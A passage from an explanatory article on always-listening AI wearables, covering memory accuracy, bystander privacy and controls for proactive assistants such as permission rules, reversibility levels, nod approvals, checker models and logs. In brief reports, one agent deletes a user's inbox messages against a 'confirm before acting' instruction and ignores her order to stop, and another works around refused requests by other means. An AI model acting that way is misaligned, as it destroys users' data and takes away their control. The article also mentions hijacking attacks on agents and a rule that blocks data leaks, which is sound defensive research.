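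The researchers compared four kinds of memory. The table shows how often each answered correctly about the simulated year when paired with the stronger of the two main language models tested.

| What the memory keeps | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 46% | 75% |
| The original text, with added notes and links | 50% | 75% |
| Summaries, about 62% as long as the original | 40% | 70% |
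| Short statements of fact, about 35% as long | 20% | 63% |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The best system correctly answered 79% of the open questions about details, but only 37% of those about when something happened, which an assistant that handles appointments needs to get right.

These figures don't measure the accuracy of any product. The researchers used inexpensive language models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably score higher. They also used clean text, without the transcription errors that come with real microphone audio, which made the test easier than real use.

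The differences between the rows are more informative. Systems that compressed the conversations more gave worse answers. Better models might write better summaries, but no model can look up a detail the summary left out. Apple did not take part in the test, but its design is closer to those at the bottom of the table than those at the top because it condenses each conversation twice.

### Deleting the evidence

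Apple deletes the sound and the transcript, so a customer can't replay the barista's voice or pass on his exact words. She also can't check whether her summary of them is right. Deletion has both effects, so Apple can't have one without the other.

Other designs balance the wearer's oversight against bystanders' privacy differently. Someone who wears Amazon's Bee can compare a summary with the stored transcript and see what it left out. She can't tell whether the software misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", because Bee discards the audio. A device that kept the audio would let her check, but it would also hold a recording of everybody who had spoken near her. Bystanders might reasonably want both the transcript and the audio deleted, even though each helps the wearer catch mistakes.

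Apple's advice to confirm important details with the people involved works well when the other person is the wearer's husband. To confirm something with the barista, she would have to tell him that her watch had taken notes on him, which he might not have known. She can hardly confirm anything with two strangers whose conversation her watch picked up from the next table. If an assistant has already acted on the summary, it is too late to confirm the details first.

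Apple's other protections have a similar drawback. The lack of speaker labels probably helps explain why Siri Recap attributed a friend's story about a musical to the reporter. Siri Recap also removes tone. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told CNN that much of a conversation's meaning lies in tone and in language that software might treat as non-essential. When the woman at lunch said "We should!", her tone was the best evidence of whether she meant it or was being polite. Without it, an assistant would have to guess, and she would have no recording to show that it had guessed wrong.

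Ding and colleagues point out that when an AI agent acts on stored memories, a summary can lose the exact date or name that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. They argue that each item in an agent's memory should carry a record of where it came from, so that someone can trace a bad action back to its cause and repair it. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers had paid more attention to storing and finding memories than to controlling or correcting them.

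CNN also asked more broadly how an assistant can know more about a person and still preserve privacy. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, answers in EPIC's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* that it may be impossible to do both. That seems too pessimistic for software that only takes notes. A wrong note usually does little harm, and the wearer can correct or delete it. If the software kept everyone's words to catch such errors, the people around her would lose more than they gained.

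Schroeder's doubt is much harder to dismiss when the assistant acts unasked. If it emails an employer or cancels an appointment because of something it overheard, the wearer needs to know what it heard to correct any mistake and prevent a repeat. A company could keep only the few sentences that led to each action, and only until the wearer had reviewed them. That would be far less intrusive than keeping a full transcript, but it would not remove the conflict. At lunch, the friend suggested the Thai restaurant for Friday. A pendant that kept only its wearer's voice would have recorded "We should!", which doesn't explain the booking. To explain it, the pendant would have to keep what the friend said.

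## Ways to limit, review and undo what the assistant does

The most dependable protections still work when the wearer isn't looking, since people's attention drifts. For example, a pendant that has no way to pay can't lose its wearer's deposit at a Thai restaurant, even if it mistakes a casual "We should!" for an instruction to book a table.

### Hours, places, tools and spending caps

The wearer can limit when and where the device listens, as Siri Recap's schedule allows. If Joseph Cox had excluded his home, his watch would not have summarised his partner's therapy session. This limit protects bystanders as well as the wearer, because the device never captures their speech. But a wearer who excludes her home loses any notes she would have wanted from there, and she has to remember to set the limit. Apple could exclude the home by default and let the wearer turn listening on there.

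She can also limit the assistant's tools, for example by letting it search for restaurants but not send messages. The software that connects the assistant to its tools has to enforce these limits, because a model may ignore an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

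Blocking one tool may leave another route open. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. A pendant that can't use the booking app might email the restaurant instead. A rule against a consequence, such as spending money, covers every route, but software then has to work out which tools have that consequence. When Yan used a language model for this, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

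*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system, tested with 16 people, in which "always allow" applies only within a stated boundary. With such a boundary, a wearer could let her assistant message her husband freely without letting it message her employer.

A spending cap limits how much a mistaken purchase can cost, but it doesn't prevent unwanted purchases below the cap. A cap of $20 per purchase also needs a daily limit, because 40 purchases could still cost $800.

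### From a suggestion to a payment

Another approach is to let the assistant act alone only when the wearer can undo the result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five levels by how far a person can reverse them and suggests a default policy for each. The table applies these levels to the dinner plan.

| What the pendant could do | Can the wearer undo it? | Level | Default policy |
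|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest booking a table | There is nothing to undo | No effect | Act alone |
| Put a draft booking in her private calendar | Yes, by deleting it | Restorable | Act, then tell her |
| Book a table with free cancellation | Yes, by cancelling | Compensable | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
| Pay a deposit | Only if the restaurant agrees to a refund | Hard to recover | Ask every time |
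| Text her friend that dinner is booked | No, once the friend has read it | Irreversible | Never act alone |

The free text message ranks above the deposit, though losing the $50 might bother the wearer more. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend reversibility to replace judgements about severity, so the wearer would still need a spending cap. An action's level can also change over time. If free cancellation ends on Thursday evening, the same booking is easy to undo on Wednesday but hard to undo on Friday.

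Unlike Horvitz's threshold, this ladder doesn't depend on how sure the assistant is that she wants dinner. That makes it cruder, and the assistant will sometimes ask when the answer is obvious. But a software update that makes the model overconfident can't cause the assistant to pay a deposit without her approval.

Lee's survey of proactive computing ranks assistants by independence, from those that give information to those that act in the physical world. It recommends reversible actions, a way for users to override them, and conservative thresholds for taking physical actions. Reversing an action may not undo its consequences. For example, an assistant that unlocks a front door can relock it in a second, but a burglar may already be inside.

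Deciding which level an action belongs to is harder than the table suggests. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 software tools and labelled 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. When one of them reviewed a sample of 148 labels with AI help, he agreed exactly with only 75 and rated 67 actions as harder to reverse than first labelled. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders learn of the action. A restaurant booking raises the same problem. The wearer can cancel it, but the restaurant still knows her name and her plans for Friday.

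### When people write the rules

Yan tested whether people who set rules in advance block more unwanted actions. 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

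One group approved or refused every action. An AI model approved some actions for a second group and left the rest for them to decide. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the AI model. Only the difference between the rule writers and those who judged every action was statistically reliable. The rules settled little in advance because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". When the assistant did ask, the rule writers approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. The reason is unclear, but choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already been careful. Participants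 in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a traveller may be glad of a lounge pass and nobody was risking their own money. But the seven extra actions resemble what a proactive assistant routinely does, and people accepted many of them. An "ask" rule therefore limits the assistant less than it appears to. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only actions the user hadn't requested, yet 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask".

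### Approving with a nod

An assistant that asks often should be easy to answer. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) built *Sensible Agent*, a headset assistant that offers help unprompted and lets its wearer reply by nodding, shaking her head, giving a thumbs-up, looking steadily at a button, humming "uh-huh" or saying a single word. A language model chooses what to offer and how to show it, and the software turns off reply methods that don't suit the situation, such as speech in a noisy place.

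Ten people from within the researchers' organisation, aged 24 to 36, tried Sensible Agent in scenes such as reading a menu, riding a bus and cooking, and also tried a conventional assistant that they had to ask aloud. On a 100-point scale, they rated the mental demand of Sensible Agent at 21, compared with 65 for the voice assistant. They also preferred Sensible Agent, rating it 6.0 out of 7 against 3.8. But each exchange with it took 28.5 seconds instead of 16.4, because it made an offer and then waited for an answer. At that speed, 40 exchanges a day would take 19 minutes.

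The comparison changed two things, since Sensible Agent both spoke first and accepted gestures. Much of the saving may have come from users not having to think of a question. The experimenter also triggered the assistant at suitable moments, so the study didn't test how people would feel about badly timed offers.

Making it easier to say yes probably doesn't make people consider the decision more carefully. The extra 12 seconds came from the two-step exchange, and there is no evidence that people spent them deliberating. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether participants made good choices, and none of the scenes involved high stakes. One participant said approvingly, "It was natural to just nod and keep going." Agreeing that readily works well when the assistant is translating a menu, but it is worrying when a deposit is involved.

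Gestures can also register a yes that the wearer didn't intend. The prototype detects a nod when the head changes direction three or four times within a set period, which could easily happen while the wearer listens to a friend's story. Five participants found that selecting a button by looking at it conflicted with reading the panel, and some deliberately looked away to avoid selecting something.

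A better design would let the wearer refuse any action easily, but approve easily only the actions she can undo. She could shake her head to decline anything and nod to accept a free booking, but she would have to open her phone to pay. Small gestures also avoid interrupting her conversation with a friend, but a friend who never hears "Yes, book it" loses a clue that the pendant was listening.

### A second model as a check

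A second model can check actions before they happen and flag those that need a person's attention, but this helps only if the wearer then refuses the doubtful ones or the software blocks them. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. In Yan's experiment, the checking model flagged all seven unrequested actions and three of the eleven necessary ones. But it left the decision to the participants, who approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

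The model in that experiment could also compare each action with the task the participant had been given, which a proactive assistant's checker would not be able to do. When the pendant books a table unprompted, there is no task, so the checker has to rely on the wearer's rules or on what is unusual for her. But an unusual action may be exactly what she wants, such as booking a table for her anniversary.

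Needless flags would also add up. Suppose an assistant takes 40 actions a day and two are wrong. If its checker caught both and flagged correct actions at the same rate as in Yan's experiment, it would flag about 12 actions, ten of them needlessly. Checking those 12 is still much less work than checking all 40.

Simple rules can do some of this without a second model. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send information out, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They replayed recorded tests in which attackers had tried to hijack an agent. The rule would have paused all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to an action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that asked only before changes. This improvement depended entirely on treating web pages as a possible route for leaks. The rule added nine approval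 requests across 1,209 ordinary runs.

A pendant that listens all day has nearly always just picked up someone's private remarks, so under this rule it would have to ask before messaging anyone new. That would protect a friend whose words might be in the message. A second model may instead expose the friend's words, because it would also need to receive the conversation to judge whether "We should!" was merely polite.

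### Delay and undo

Yan suggests, but did not test, a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. Gmail's "undo send" works roughly this way, holding an email for up to 30 seconds before sending it.

If a pendant's assistant books a restaurant table unless the wearer cancels within ten seconds, it treats her silence as consent. The countdown protects her only if she notices it, and she could easily miss it while talking at lunch. The assistant could instead wait to book until she next picks up her phone and can approve it. She might lose the table, but that usually matters less than being booked for a dinner she didn't want. For a train that leaves in five minutes, waiting could make her miss it, so the assistant should show her the ticket right away and let her buy it.

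An undo button may not fully reverse an action. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: the system must have saved that state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A restaurant booking fails the last condition as soon as the restaurant receives it.

Restoring the earlier state can also destroy later work. In tests, an agent edited a file and a person then changed it. Restoring the original file erased the person's work every time. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, provided the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. Similarly, if the pendant moved a meeting to make room for dinner and a colleague then added an agenda, restoring the old calendar entry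 would delete the agenda.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a chronological list of actions with an undo button beside each reversible one. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the interface should make that clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up message.

### What a log can hold

A log of actions can include much less about other people than a transcript does. For the dinner, it could list the time, the restaurant, the cost, the permission the assistant relied on, the cancellation deadline, and the wearer's own words, "We should!" It could also note that "another person suggested dinner on Friday", without the friend's name or exact words. The wearer could then see why the pendant booked a table, but couldn't check whether it misheard the day.

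If the device also keeps the friend's sentence so that the wearer can check it, it could store that sentence separately and delete it when free cancellation ends. It could keep the rest of the log longer with little harm to the friend.

This works less well when the reason for an action is private. Suppose the pendant hears that the barista's sister is ill and orders a get-well card. Even if the log omits the reason, the order reveals that somebody is ill. To prevent this, the assistant would have to avoid acting unasked on what it hears about other people's health, money or relationships, and the wearer would lose some thoughtful gestures.

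Ding and colleagues point out that a permanent, unalterable log helps people investigate what an agent did but makes it impossible to delete anything on request. Keeping bystanders' words out of the log from the start would avoid much of this problem.

### Memories that cause the next mistake

An unwanted dinner is over by Saturday, but a false memory that the wearer loves Thai food can cause another booking next month. Besides the origin of each memory, Ding and colleagues therefore want an agent to record:

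- what permits the memory to influence an action
- which people and tasks it applies to
- whether it can change or expire
- which decisions it affected, so that someone can reverse them
- whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act

With these details, "We should!" would remain evidence about one conversation, and the assistant could not turn it into a standing instruction to book restaurants. The survey also proposes that software never widen a memory's permissions or scope on its own, that summaries preserve their sources, and that deleting a memory also delete everything derived from it, including summaries.

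Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any way to roll back a mistake. In a test the survey cites, memory systems almost never updated the entries that depended on a changed entry, scoring 3% on one task and 1% on another. If the barista asked the wearer to delete her note about his sister, a reminder based on that note might survive, and the wearer might not know the reminder exists. In another study the survey cites, the system had created 96% of 2,050 stored memories without the user asking.

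Rolling back is risky too, because an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment it no longer has a record of making. Ding and colleagues therefore want agents to keep records of irreversible actions separate from the state being restored. These proposals complement the action ladder, which can stop a bad payment but can't correct the belief that led to it. Their weakness is that much of the record-keeping serves the user, and a complete history of where each memory came from would show which friend said what.

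### Listening only when the wearer chooses

The most direct way to avoid these problems is for the device to stop listening continuously. Tussa and Heredia designed The Pen, an assistant worn behind the ear, for short periods of use. During a session, the wearer presses it to take a photo or holds it down to ask a question, and a vibration indicates what the device is doing.

The six participants, aged 18 to 53, used it for 12 to 30 minutes while studying or working at a whiteboard. They felt more in control, and several liked using it only at selected moments. But they sometimes had to stop and try again when the camera failed to capture what they wanted. They were also uncomfortable using it around others, partly because people could hear them and see the camera. Deliberate use therefore limits this discomfort to the session but doesn't remove it.

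This is weak evidence that deliberate use is better than continuous listening, because the participants had no always-listening device to compare the Pen with, and the sessions were too short to show whether they would keep using it. They also wanted more proactive help, which the design gives up. The Pen would miss the dinner plan unless the woman wore it to lunch. It couldn't recover a sentence she had just failed to hear, and someone with memory loss might forget to put it on.

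Some unprompted help doesn't require a microphone. If the wearer types "Thai, Friday?" into her calendar, an assistant can offer to book a table without listening to her conversation with a friend. An assistant that relied only on typed text would help less often, but she could see why it made the offer by rereading what she wrote.

### Where wearers and bystanders want different things

Most of these remedies take effect after the device has captured a conversation. A spending cap protects the wearer's money, and an undo button lets her cancel a dinner she didn't want, but neither helps a stranger whose remarks are already in the assistant's memory. The limits that help strangers are those that turn the microphone off. The tools that let bystanders signal a refusal could also help, if devices complied with the signal.

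Someone who knows the wearer benefits more from limits on what the assistant can do. For example, a rule that the assistant never sends messages on its own stops it from passing a friend's secret to an employer, though the wearer can still read the secret.

The two sides disagree most about whether the assistant should keep the words that led to each action. A company can reduce that conflict by letting the assistant act without being asked only when it relies on the wearer's own messages, calendar or instructions. When the reason is something another person said, the assistant would only make a suggestion. The pendant could then mention the Thai restaurant after lunch, but the woman would have to book the table herself.
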